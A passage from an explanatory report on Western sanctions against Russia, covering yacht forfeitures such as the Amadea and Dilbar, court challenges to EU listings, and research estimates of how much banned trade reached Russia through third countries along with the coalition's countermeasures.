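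Khudainatov slowed the case down. He missed three depositions (sworn questioning before trial). Once, he reported a medical emergency at 3am on the day the government's lawyers were due to travel to question him. Ho extended the deadline for gathering evidence four times. But the government didn't sue until half of the 35 months between the warrant and the forfeiture had passed, so obstruction in court can't explain the whole delay.

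By July 2025 the government had spent about $32 million on moving and keeping the yacht, according to Ho (2025) in *Opinion and Order*. The final bill was $36 million, and the yacht sold for 37 per cent less than its pre-war value of $300 million, as Hessoun (2026) reports in *Yachts russes saisis*. Forbes estimates that this left the government with about $150 million. Congress had passed a law allowing such money to go to Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Post, but Forbes found no sign that any of the yacht money would.

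The Amadea was a relatively favourable case for the US government. According to Forbes, American prosecutors have long experience of confiscating drug cartels' property, while many EU countries lack a clear procedure for confiscation.

### Listed people who went to court

There are good reasons not to make confiscation much easier. Tom Firestone, a lawyer specialising in international investigations, warned in 2022 that seizures can hurt "innocent people who have nothing to do with the war", as Hussein reported for the Associated Press. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed bills that would have made it easier for the government to seize Russian assets.

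Europe's largest yacht case, that of the Dilbar, supports that caution. The yacht, worth about $600 million, was in a German shipyard for a refit when the war began and has been stuck there since. Journalists had long linked it to the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov. In 2016 he set up the trust that owns it, and his sister was a beneficiary for a time. Both deny owning the yacht. The EU sanctioned them both but removed the sister from its list in 2025. The shipyard, Lürssen, which was paying for the upkeep, then sued the German authorities.

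In 2026, after Germany had kept the $600 million yacht frozen for four years, a court in Frankfurt ruled that the sanctions no longer applied to it because the authorities had not shown that Usmanov had any influence over the trust. Usmanov may control the trust despite the ruling. The decision could still be appealed when The Moscow Times' *German Court Rules EU Sanctions No Longer Apply to Superyacht* (2026) reported it.

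People on the EU's sanctions list can also challenge their listing in the EU's courts in Luxembourg. Nearly 100 cases about the 2022 sanctions were pending there by September 2023, according to Lonardo's *Challenging EU Sanctions against Russia*. The courts won't review the EU's overall strategy, such as which industries it targets. They can annul an individual's listing, but the annulment helps only the person who sued.

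Some people have successfully challenged their listings in court. In March 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the listing of Violetta Prigozhina because the Council had shown little more than that she was the mother of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. In April 2024 the court annulled the original listings of the bankers Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman for lack of evidence. The two men's assets stayed frozen because that judgment covered only the period up to March 2023 and the Council had since renewed both listings.

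The Council can therefore lose a case and still keep the freeze if it renews the listing on better grounds before the court rules. This makes freezes harder to overturn in court, but someone listed by mistake may spend years challenging a decision that the Council has already replaced.

### What became of the task forces

KleptoCapture lasted less than three years. On 5 February 2025 Pam Bondi, President Trump's new attorney general, disbanded it in a memo about drug cartels. The memo also closed two older Justice Department teams that pursued corrupt foreign officials' money. The prosecutors returned to their previous posts, and the department redirected the teams' resources to cartels and organised crime. According to Meduza's *U.S. Justice Department disbands task force* (2025), the changes were to last at least 90 days, after which the department could extend them or make them permanent.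 In a letter, the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2025) asked Bondi to reconsider.

The decision did not end cases already in court. The government won the Amadea's forfeiture six weeks after the memo, sold the yacht that September and defended the judgment on appeal the next year. The decision probably did more harm to investigations that had not yet reached a judge, because tracing an owner through several companies requires people who know the case.

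REPO faded with less publicity. In August 2026 Forbes was still using REPO's total of $58 billion, which was by then more than three years old. In late 2025 the Commission's website still described the EU's Freeze and Seize Task Force.

Of that $58 billion, governments had confiscated about $3 billion by Forbes' count, or 5 per cent. Four of the 20 yachts were among the confiscated assets, and three of those had been sold. Even that overstates what sanctions law achieved:

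- The Amadea is the only one of the three that a coalition government sold after winning a forfeiture case over sanctions.
- The Axioma went to auction in Gibraltar because the bank JPMorgan had lent money against it, and the freeze put the owner in default.
- Antigua and Barbuda, which is outside the coalition, sold the Alfa Nero under a new law on dangerous ships after its sewage system failed and began polluting the harbour. The government spent the proceeds on its own debts.

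REPO's first forfeiture allowed $5.4 million to go to Ukraine, but Forbes could not trace any money from yachts to Ukraine. The Tango, the first yacht KleptoCapture seized, was still moored in Palma in August 2026 with about ten crew on board. The United States had spent around $14 million maintaining it but still did not own it.

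## How much of the banned trade reached Russia through third countries

By mid-March 2022, the coalition had imposed most of its export bans, on goods including chips, aircraft parts, industrial machinery and luxury cars. Its companies then sold far less to Russia, but traders in Turkey, Kazakhstan or Hong Kong, whose governments had imposed no ban, could still buy these goods and resell them there. The amount that reached Russia this way matters because allies that wanted to keep AI chips from a project abroad would have to rely on the same kind of export control.

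Estimates range from about a tenth of the lost trade to most of it. They differ largely because researchers counted different things.

### Diversion, substitution and the leakage ratio

Russia could replace the lost goods in two ways. In diversion, coalition goods still reach Russia, but through a third country: a dealer in Kazakhstan buys a German car and sells it to a customer in Moscow. In substitution, the customer buys a Chinese car instead. (Economists often use "trade diversion" to mean substitution, and call the Kazakh dealer's business "rerouted", "intermediated" or "roundabout" trade.)

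The leakage ratio compares diversion with the direct trade that the ban stopped:

leakage ratio = diverted trade ÷ (direct trade before the ban − direct trade after it)

Suppose coalition companies sold Russia $100 million of pumps a year before the ban and $20 million afterwards, under existing contracts that the rules let them finish. Direct trade fell by $80 million. If traders in third countries pass on $8 million of coalition pumps to Russia, the leakage ratio is 8 ÷ 80, or 10 per cent.

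Russia can still be well supplied with pumps despite such a low leakage ratio. If Chinese factories also sell it an extra $60 million of their own pumps, it ends up with $88 million of pumps, not much less than before. Suppose traders also pass on $40 million of a specialised chip that nobody outside the coalition makes. The leakage ratio for the chip is five times higher, yet Russia is worse supplied with chips than it is with pumps.

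| $ million a year | Pumps | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trade before the ban | 100 | 100 |
| Direct trade after the ban | 20 | 20 |
| Diversion | 8 | 40 |
| Leakage ratio | 10% | 50% |
| Substitution | 60 | 0 |
| Russia's total supply after the ban | 88 | 60 |

The leakage ratio is therefore a poor guide to how well supplied the target is. It is more useful for judging enforcement, because every diverted good comes from a coalition company that some government can question or fine, whereas a Chinese-made pump involves no such company.

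### How researchers find trade that Russia does not publish

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures after the invasion. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022) rebuilds them from the records of 38 trading partners that account for 80 per cent of Russia's trade. These records show what each country reported selling to Russia but are much less reliable about where the goods came from, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of diversion.

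One sign of diversion to Russia is that goods recorded as exports to a third country are not recorded as imports there. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, compared EU and UK records of exports to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan with those two countries' import records. The figures never match exactly, partly because importers include freight and insurance, but the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports was fairly stable from 2017 to 2021. In 2022 it fell by about 50 percentage points for sanctioned goods and about 15 points for other goods. About $800 million of sanctioned goods were missing from the import records. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded only 30 per cent of the exports Europe reported for one category of vehicle parts, and only 17 per cent for one category of engine parts. The EU did not restrict transit through Russia in 2022, and the missing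 goods most likely entered Russia in transit and stayed there.

A second method is to compare banned goods with unbanned ones. A rise in European exports to Kazakhstan is weak evidence by itself, since a booming Kazakh economy or demand from Russian emigrants could also explain it. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov therefore made three comparisons at once: before the sanctions with after, sales to Russia's neighbours with sales to the rest of the world, and banned goods with unbanned ones. A local boom should have raised exports of unbanned goods just as fast, but European exports of banned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose about 30 per cent more than exports of other goods.

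These three countries belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia and Belarus, so goods can cross from them into Russia with few checks. Many Russians also moved to Georgia, which is outside the union, but there was no such extra rise in banned goods there. Emigrants are therefore unlikely to explain the extra rise in the three union countries.

The economists describe the fall in direct exports to Russia as around 80 per cent steeper for banned goods than for others. They base this on a coefficient of −0.785 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to about 54 per cent, so the commonly cited 80 per cent is too high. It is not in doubt that direct exports of banned goods fell more steeply.

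Customs codes also blur the comparison because one code can cover both banned and legal goods. The EU banned champagne and allowed prosecco, for example, but a single code covers all sparkling wine. Javorcik explains in a Project Syndicate article that exporters can exploit this by labelling a banned industrial X-ray machine as a dental one, which is allowed. The statistics do show that Europe became slightly more likely to export goods resembling banned ones to the three countries. That might be mislabelling or honest trade in the nearest legal alternative.

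Rerouted trade is easiest to spot when it causes sudden demand in a small economy. Kolyandr (2024), in *West Seeks to Increase the Costs of Russia Sanctions Evasion*, points out that landlocked Armenia and Kyrgyzstan started buying maritime navigation equipment from the EU. In January 2024 alone, Armenia bought €6.5 million of it and Kyrgyzstan almost €1 million. The United Arab Emirates increased its purchases of European aircraft parts almost fifteenfold, to €23.6 million in a month, while Russia's direct purchases fell from €13 million to zero. This method doesn't work for China, which imports so much from Europe that any goods bound for Russia don't stand out.

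These signs could all have an innocent explanation. Western companies that lose the Russian market look for other customers, and Russian buyers look for other suppliers. A third country's imports from the West and exports to Russia could therefore both rise without it re-exporting any Western goods to Russia. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, tried to separate this from evasion by comparing ten countries friendly to Russia, including China and Turkey, with 86 neutral ones. Both groups could trade with Russia as before, so innocent shifts in trade should have affected them similarly.

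After the invasion, countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral countries to sell it a given type of military good. Coalition countries also became 4 points more likely to sell such goods to the friendly countries than to the neutral ones. The first result could mean only that friendly governments let their own manufacturers sell to Russia, but the two results together are hard to explain unless some coalition goods were rerouted to Russia through friendly countries. The study measures only whether any trade took place, so it can't show what share of the banned trade reached Russia this way.

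Scheckenhofer and colleagues tested this more directly using re-exports, meaning goods that a country imports and sends on without altering them. Among the friendly countries, only Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan report these separately. They were 13.5 percentage points more likely than neutral countries to re-export military goods to Russia in 2022, but only 1.7 points more likely in 2023, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Diversion through these three countries may have faded, or traders may have moved to places that publish less data.

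Researchers have also obtained Russia's customs records through unofficial channels. These list individual shipments, often with the brand and the country of manufacture, and are much better evidence than other countries' trade totals. They are reasonably complete only up to 2023.

### The Eurasian route in 2022

The lowest estimate of leakage comes from trade through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. *The Eurasian roundabout* compares March to December 2022 with the average for the same months in 2017 to 2021. EU and UK exports of banned goods to Russia fell by $42.9 billion, and their exports of the same goods to the three countries rose by $4 billion. If Russia received the whole increase, leakage was about 9 per cent of the fall in direct exports. In her article, Javorcik put the share for this route at 5 to 10 per cent and noted that it was rising.

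Some of those goods must have stayed in Kazakhstan, which would make the true ratio lower. But many Western companies left Russia by choice, so the bans caused only part of the $42.9 billion fall, which would make the true ratio higher. The bigger limitation is that the estimate covers only three countries in the first ten months and leaves out Turkey, the Emirates, Hong Kong and China. It therefore can't be the leakage ratio for the sanctions as a whole, though people sometimes quote it that way.

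Products also varied widely around this average. Extra exports to the three countries equalled more than 60 per cent of the fall in exports to Russia for cars with the largest class of petrol engine, and about 60 per cent for printers. The ratio was above 50 per cent for more than 230 product categories. For computers, it was well over 200 per cent, as European exports to the three countries rose by $115 million while exports to Russia fell by $49 million. Either the three countries kept many of the computers, or Russians were also using this route to replace computers they had previously bought elsewhere.

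Chupilkin and colleagues found that durable consumer goods made up a disproportionate share of this trade. Well-off buyers will pay a middleman's markup on a car, but a factory may struggle to pass on the extra cost of a component. New routes took two to four months to set up, though the first signs appeared within weeks of the sanctions.

The trade was small for Europe but very large for the intermediary countries. The extra exports from the EU, the UK and the US equalled 8 to 11 per cent of annual GDP in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. With extra goods from China and Turkey included, the figure for Kyrgyzstan reached as much as 90 per cent. Trade on that scale gives a government a strong reason not to examine it too closely.

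The ifo Institute, a German economics research centre, examined goods that are critical to Russia's economy or important for its military industry. Its paper *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey* reports that Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Turkey exported 50 times as much of these goods to Russia in 2022 as in a 2019 baseline.

The figure uses an odd baseline, those countries' exports of general goods to all destinations in 2019, so it does not mean that their sales of critical goods to Russia grew fiftyfold. It can't be a comparison of total dollars either, because Turkey alone exports well over $100 billion of goods a year, and fifty times that would be more than twice the size of Russia's entire economy. The institute was probably comparing growth rates or typical trade flows with those of ordinary trade. The result is good evidence of abnormal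 trade, but it can't be used to calculate how much of the banned trade reached Russia.

The institute's market shares are more useful. After March 2022, former Soviet countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) supplied 8 per cent of Russia's imports of goods important for weapons and 3 per cent of its imports of goods critical to the economy. China supplied 51 per cent of the goods in the study.

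### Following the brand or the factory

European export records miss goods that European companies sell but ship from outside Europe. One example is an American smartphone made in China. Before 2022, a trading company in Ireland sold the phones to Russia. Afterwards, traders in Hong Kong, the Emirates, Turkey and elsewhere sold them instead. The phones had never passed through Ireland and were recorded as Chinese exports throughout. Anyone looking only at where goods came from might conclude that Russia had switched to a Chinese product.

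In *Decision to leave* (2024), Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues used the trademarks in Russian customs records to separate Western brands sold through neutral countries from neutral brands. The records contain around 12 million import transactions for 2022 alone. They classed a brand as Western if traders in sanctioning countries had handled more than half of its sales to Russia from 2016 to 2021, and checked the largest brands against a list of their owners.

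By 2023, diversion had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in industrial goods and in dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Substitution had replaced a further 39 per cent for industrial goods and 23 per cent for dual-use goods, bringing the totals to about 60 per cent and a little over 40 per cent. The records do not properly cover goods that enter Russia from the rest of the Eurasian Economic Union, so diversion through Kazakhstan and its neighbours would add to these totals.

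The study also shows that imports fell most for brands whose owners went further than the law required and announced that they were leaving Russia completely. Neutral middlemen made up for part of that drop. Their share of those brands' sales rose by 44 percentage points, compared with 21 points for brands whose owners were playing for time.

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, also used Russian customs records, but sorted the goods by where they were made. They compiled 35 countries' lists of banned products, which together covered 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Imports of a banned product from a country that had banned it fell by 62 per cent relative to unbanned trade, and by nearly 80 per cent by December 2023. Imports of the same products from friendly countries rose by close to 150 per cent. Almost all of this increase was in goods recorded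 as made elsewhere, particularly in the coalition.

Russia's total imports of banned products fell by only 27 per cent. Egorov and colleagues conclude that Russia had offset about half of the loss. Most of the offset was diversion, so their results imply a leakage ratio not far below 50 per cent.

Even so, the bans reduced the revenue of Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports by 14 per cent compared with similar firms, and by about 20 per cent for those in science and technology. The firms' suppliers and customers lost sales too.

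In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, a study for the Japanese research institute RIETI, Ito (2026) came to nearly the opposite view of how Russia coped. Using United Nations trade records up to 2024, he estimates that the embargoes cut EU exports of banned goods to Russia by 73 per cent, and by 93 per cent for the goods of most military use. China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea made up for about half of the roughly $20 billion fall in EU exports in 2022, and for almost all of the fall in 2023. Ito compares each year with the one before, so the 2023 figure covers only that year's further fall, and these countries had still not replaced everything Russia had lost since the invasion.

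Ito then tested whether these countries were passing on European goods. If they were, a country that imported more of a product from the EU should have exported more of the same product to Russia. He found a weak link. A 1 per cent rise in imports from the EU typically went with a rise of 0.02 or 0.03 per cent in exports to Russia. He concluded that Russia relied mainly on substitution.

The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because they would classify the same shipment differently. Suppose a Japanese factory makes a chip for an American company and a Hong Kong distributor sells it to Russia. Egorov and colleagues would count it as diversion because it was made in Japan. Chupilkin and colleagues would count it as diversion if the customs form named the American brand, but if the form named no brand, they would group the chip with neutral goods and it would look like substitution.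 Ito's test would not count it as diversion, since it never entered the EU.

Ito's test also leaves out Hong Kong, the Emirates, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan as transit countries, and it is bound to be weak for China because European goods headed for Russia are a tiny part of China's imports. The studies that use Russian customs records deserve more weight because they follow actual shipments. They suggest that by 2023 between a fifth and a half of the lost direct trade was reaching Russia through third countries, at least for industrial and dual-use goods.

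### Goods for weapons

The coalition cares most about the 50 types of banned goods that Russia's weapons makers need most, such as chips, navigation equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. It calls these common high-priority items. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) has tracked them closely.

Two of its reports from early 2024 found that Russia was importing nearly the same value of these goods as before the war. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) put imports in the first ten months of 2023 at $8.77 billion, 10 per cent below the pre-war level. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper with Bruegel, put imports for the whole year at $12.5 billion, only 2 per cent below. Between the two reports, the coalition had added five types of goods to the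 list, and December was the year's busiest month.

The bans at first cut average monthly imports sharply, from $1.08 billion to $0.59 billion. Imports then recovered to $1.06 billion, by which time the routes had changed almost completely.

| Place the final shipment left from | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition countries | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Mainland China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
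| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| Elsewhere | 6.9% | 8.8% |

These shares understate Central Asia's role, because Russian customs records miss much of the trade inside the customs union.

The same figures give a rough leakage ratio for military goods. Direct shipments from coalition countries fell from about $6.7 billion in 2021 to $0.7 billion in 2023, a drop of $6 billion. In 2023, 40.3 per cent of the imports, or about $5 billion, were still products of companies headquartered in the coalition. Subtracting the direct shipments leaves about $4.3 billion that came through third countries. If all of that were new, the leakage ratio would be about 70 per cent.

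That ratio is an upper limit, since Russia already bought some Western products through Hong Kong and China before the war. If everything Hong Kong shipped to Russia in 2021 was Western products, the ratio drops to about 40 per cent, and similar purchases through mainland China would lower it further. Still, leakage was probably worse for these goods than for banned trade in general, although the coalition was trying hardest to stop them. Egorov and colleagues found no fall in imports of the critical components that go directly into weapons, while imports of banned products overall fell by 27 per cent. An army at war will pay for components when civilian manufacturers would do without them.

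Weapons recovered in Ukraine show the same pattern. Ukrainian investigators had identified 2,797 foreign parts in Russian missiles, drones and vehicles when Bilousova and colleagues published their report. Companies from coalition countries made 95 per cent of these parts, and American companies alone made 72 per cent. China accounted for only 4 per cent.

Hilgenstock and colleagues acknowledge two ways to read this. Russian engineers may be unable to replace Western chips with Chinese ones, in which case tighter enforcement would hurt Russia. Or they may not have tried very hard, because the Western chips kept arriving. A count of parts also doesn't measure current trade, because some of the chips may have come from stocks Russia built up before the invasion.

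### Supplies in 2026

KSE's latest figures look much better for the coalition. The first edition of its quarterly *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia's imports of high-priority items had fallen by more than half in value and stayed down for an extended period. The second edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) says they have still not returned to pre-war levels.

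Much of the improvement may come from a change in the data. The 2024 reports used Russian customs records, which are incomplete after 2023. The 2026 reports instead rely on exports to Russia reported by other countries, and countries that fear sanctions have a reason to underreport. Risinger and colleagues write that their method systematically undercounts evasion, and that China and Hong Kong appear to be important sources of the gap. The countries with usable data normally supply 97 or 98 per cent of all Russia's imports, but the missing countries matter more for military goods. The Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of the high-priority items in 2023, publish no detailed trade data.

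Both sets of data show that direct trade from the coalition has practically disappeared. The total Russia receives is much less certain, so it would be wrong to conclude that the bans went from failing in 2023 to halving supplies by 2026.

China now supplies between 75 and 85 per cent of the reported imports, up from 25 to 30 per cent before the war. That leaves at most a quarter for Hong Kong, Turkey, Central Asia and everyone else together. China's growing share does not always mean that it has replaced the lost goods, as four cases show:

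- **Power converters.** Russia used to buy these from China and the coalition in roughly equal amounts. By 2023 Chinese sales had replaced nearly all of the coalition's, and in 2025 China supplied 95 per cent.
- **Parts for radar and displays.** China's share rose from 39 to 81 per cent, but the value of its sales fell by more than half. It has a larger part of a much smaller trade.
- **Chips.** Hong Kong took over from the coalition in two important categories, including processors. Since Hong Kong's chip business is largely re-export, many of these are probably still coalition products.
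- **Bearings and optical parts.** Russia turned to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand more than to China, and its supply has probably fallen little.

Trade through third countries has not fully replaced Russia's earlier supply of the most sensitive chips. Russia bought about $20 million of them a month from the Netherlands in 2021 and $63 million in December of that year, apparently to build a stockpile. Hong Kong's monthly sales to Russia since then have barely matched the earlier Dutch trade alone.

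Smaller routes open and close quickly. India's sales of one group of electronics to Russia were between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023, rose to $137 million in August 2024, and fell to $7 million that September, after the US warned Indian banks. Malaysia's sales of bearings and optical parts peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025. A yearly average would miss most of these changes, and so would a researcher who checked only the countries that had been a problem the year before.

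Trade through Central Asia seems to have shrunk but not stopped. Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026) summarises a study by the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a group in Washington. Kazakhstan's exports of high-priority goods to Russia rose by more than 400 per cent in 2022 and have fallen sharply over the past two years, but exports of some of these goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose again in 2025. The centre does not think the Kazakh government is systematically complicit. Traders can import Western electronics as civilian goods and send them across an open border under local trade codes.

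The fall in Kazakhstan's exports is hard to confirm, because the UN data that KSE uses include no figures from the country after February 2024. Still, Risinger and Hilgenstock find little evidence that coalition countries have diverted high-priority goods through the customs union on a large scale. The main exception is network equipment, where exports from Sweden, Latvia and the United States to Russia's neighbours rose. They can't tell whether goods were diverted through Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, because those places import so much from the coalition anyway.

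### What Russia pays

Diversion also costs Russia money, since each middleman takes a cut and sellers know Russia has few alternatives. The studies measure this cost in different ways, so their figures are easy to confuse.

*Decision to leave* reports that prices of Western-branded goods rose about 25 per cent more than those of similar neutral brands. The gap opened in the spring of 2022 and levelled off in mid-2023. It applied to roughly 35 per cent of Russia's imports under sanctions. Prices of goods with military uses rose further.

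For the high-priority items, Risinger and Hilgenstock compare the price Russia pays per item in each customs category with the price other buyers pay. They cap extreme prices, which are common in trade statistics, and weight the results by quantity. In 2025 Russia paid about four times as much as China's other customers, a premium of about 300 per cent. The premium was also close to 300 per cent for computer-controlled machine tools, the one group whose imports have grown since 2022. Russia bought most of these tools from the coalition before the war and now has almost no supplier other than China.

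Russia's premium over world prices on everything it buys, however, has been below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have declined recently. The premium on Chinese goods is much larger, partly because it compares Russia only with China's other customers. The overall figure also includes wireless equipment, which Russia buys from non-Chinese suppliers at a discount, and common electronic parts, for which it pays those suppliers only slightly more than the world price.

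The fourfold figure may partly reflect better machines. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, possibly because Russian factories ordered better models than China's other customers did. A customs category can contain both cheap and expensive machines, and now that Russia can't buy German machine tools, it may be ordering the best Chinese ones. But the premium doubled quickly in 2023, when China began selling Russia much more, which looks more like sellers charging more because Russia had fewer alternatives.

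Higher prices mean that trade values overstate how much Russia receives. If the prices of all high-priority items had risen by 25 per cent, the 2 per cent fall in value in 2023 would mean that the quantity fell by about 22 per cent. The real fall in quantity was probably smaller, because Risinger and Hilgenstock found no consistent overall rise in the prices Russia pays.

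## Attempts to close the third-country routes

Traders needed two to four months to set up new routes into Russia after the bans of early 2022. The coalition usually took a year or more to respond, and it first banned exports to a re-exporting country, Kyrgyzstan, only in April 2026.

The coalition had one tool in place before goods began reaching Russia through third countries, the American foreign direct product rule. Because that rule covers foreign goods made with American technology, a Hong Kong dealer who resold a Malaysian-made chip to Russia could be breaking American law from the start. But American officials couldn't inspect the dealer's warehouse. Most of the later measures were meant to identify such dealers or to cut off their supplies and payments.

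### How long each response took

The table counts delays for goods and payments from July 2022, when the new routes were working. Trade statistics come out some months late, so officials probably learned of the problem later than that, and the table slightly overstates the delays. For crypto, it counts from the EU measure that Russians were evading, so those two figures are upper limits.

| Leak | Clock starts | Countermeasure | Months |
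|---|---|---|---|
| Military goods resold by third countries | July 2022 | Shared list of high-priority items, 2023 | 6 to 17 |
| The same | July 2022 | EU power to ban exports to a whole country, June 2023 | 11 |
| Foreign banks handling the payments | July 2022 | US order threatening those banks, December 2023 | 17 |
| EU exporters not checking the final buyer | July 2022 | Wider EU duties on exporters, adopted June 2024, in force December 2024 | 29 |
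| Kyrgyz resale of EU goods | July 2022 | First use of the EU's country-wide ban, April 2026 | 45 |
| A sanctioned crypto exchange's business moving to other Russian firms | February 2025 | EU ban on all Russian crypto providers, April 2026 | 14 |
| Russian banks moving to crypto platforms abroad | April 2026 | EU ban on 14 platforms, July 2026 | 3 |

Re:Russia's *Southern Corridor* (2023) summarises an investigation by Radio Free Europe, which found that Kazakhstan had sold Russia $127,000 of computers in 2021 and about $296 million in 2022. By the last quarter of 2022, Russia was importing 25 per cent more chips and other dual-use goods than before the war.

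Drafting the law was not the main obstacle either. The EU could have banned exports to Kyrgyzstan at any time in the 34 months before it did so. It moved fastest on crypto platforms, probably because no European industry depended on them. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) says the EU stopped sanctioning Russian exchanges one at a time because, after it listed the exchange Garantex, other Russian firms took over the business. Three months later, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026) reported that Russian banks had switched to platforms in third countries.

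### The shared list and the contract clause

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan published their list of common high-priority items in 2023 and have since expanded it twice. The list gives customs officers, banks and exporters the same customs codes to check first. It also gave the coalition's sanctions envoys something specific to ask for on their joint trips to China, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

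By the end of 2023 the list had made no visible difference, and imports of the listed goods were almost back to their pre-war value. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions also tracked a wider set of components found in Russian weapons, and monthly imports of those were 27 per cent lower than before the war, even though some were not under sanctions. One would hope to see the larger fall in the listed goods. The coalition had added codes gradually, so some had been on the list for only a few months, and it had chosen the goods that the Russian army needed most and would pay most to get.

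The EU also made its exporters responsible for what happened after a sale. Contracts for dual-use goods and advanced technology must forbid the buyer from reselling them to Russia. *How the West Seeks to Make Russia's Sanctions Evasion More Expensive* (Kolyandyr, 2024) describes how the EU widened these duties in June 2024. Exporters and their subsidiaries must make "best efforts" to identify the final buyer and must assess the risk of diversion. Governments can punish companies that fail to check, as well as those that knowingly sell to smugglers.

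Suppose a German firm sells a machine tool to a dealer in Istanbul, who signs a clause against re-exporting it to Russia and ships it there anyway. The dealer has broken the contract but no Turkish sanctions law. To enforce the clause, the German firm would have to discover the resale and sue its own customer. The clause probably has more effect on the German firm, which can no longer say it never asked where the machine was going.

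It also exposed European exporters to a new risk of lawsuits from foreign buyers they stopped supplying. In April 2026 the EU extended its ban on satisfying such claims to many buyers in third countries.

European officials privately admitted to Kolyandyr that the 2024 rules would not solve the problem, since the EU cannot check everything it exports. He thought the coalition had by then given up on stopping all re-exports and was trying to make them more expensive. His figures still showed suspicious trade. In June 2024 Russia bought €30,000 of power-generation equipment directly from the EU, down from €35 million three years earlier. Over the same period, the Emirates' monthly purchases grew more than fivefold, to €54.8 million, and Turkey's grew by 42 per cent, to €48.6 million. Together those increases were larger than the fall in Russia's purchases, so some of the equipment must have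 stayed in the Emirates and Turkey.

### Listing the middlemen

A government that identifies a dealer can put it on a sanctions or export-control list, which bars domestic companies from supplying it or, under stricter listings, from doing any business with it. The United States made 1,522 Russia-related listings in 2023, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. Most of the targets were in Russia. Across all its sanctions programmes that year, the United States listed 145 people and companies in China, 92 in the United Arab Emirates and 50 in Turkey.

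The EU's totals are smaller but still growing. It put 60 companies and other organisations under tighter export controls in April 2026 and 51 more in July, some of them outside Russia. Ismailov (2026), in *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*, counted two Kazakh and three Kyrgyz companies among July's targets. In October, the Council of the EU announced sanctions on another nine entities and three people in *Closing loopholes* (2026).

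Middlemen are easy to replace. Many of the Kazakh and Kyrgyz dealers in the Radio Free Europe investigation were shell companies registered in the first months of the war. One Kazakh company brought more than 100 shipments of dual-use electronics into Russia on a single day in December 2022. If a government lists a company like that, its owners can register another, probably long before the EU's members agree on the next sanctions package.

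Sanctions listings work better on targets with a business to protect. In April 2026 the EU removed five foreign financial firms from its list because they had closed the loopholes they were listed for.

KSE Institute (2024) had advised the coalition to begin with individual intermediaries and, if that failed, to impose quotas or bans on particular goods for whole countries. The EU followed roughly that order, but took more than two years to do so.

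### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order that allowed the US Treasury to punish foreign banks for significant transactions that helped Russia's military industry. These were secondary sanctions, since they targeted foreigners with no other connection to the United States. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) notes that the order covered conduct entirely outside the United States, including indirect help such as handling a customer's dealings. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) adds that a bank could be punished without knowing what a payment was for.

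The Treasury could freeze a foreign bank's American assets or restrict its accounts at American banks, as the consultancy K2 Integrity explains. A large Chinese bank might earn a few thousand dollars by processing a Russian factory's payment for bearings, but it needs an account at an American bank to settle billions of dollars in payments for other customers. Even a small chance of losing that account outweighs the fee. The bank will probably refuse the factory's payment, and may refuse legal Russian payments too, because checking each one costs more than the bank earns from it.

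Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia began delaying or refusing Russian payments. By June 2024, the International Working Group had found that exports to Russia from the main transit countries were starting to fall.

Kolyandyr found that Russian importers then turned to small third-country banks that did not fear exclusion from the American market. Payments through these banks cost more and were less certain to arrive. Some importers paid in cryptocurrency or gold. By 2026 the EU was also pursuing companies that arranged netting, in which firms offset what they owe each other.

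The trade partly fell and partly moved to other countries. India's electronics sales to Russia surged briefly in August 2024, and the surge ended when Washington warned Indian banks. This suggests that the threat worked wherever the Treasury directed it, but that the Treasury had to keep finding the next country. Nobody has published the value of the payments that banks refused. Russia's reported imports of high-priority items later fell, but the data sources changed after 2023, so the fall doesn't establish how much trade the threat stopped.

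Still, this was probably the most effective of the coalition's countermeasures. It needed no cooperation from the Chinese or Turkish governments, because the banks enforced it on themselves. It depended on the dollar, so the EU could not easily have done the same.

### The ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan

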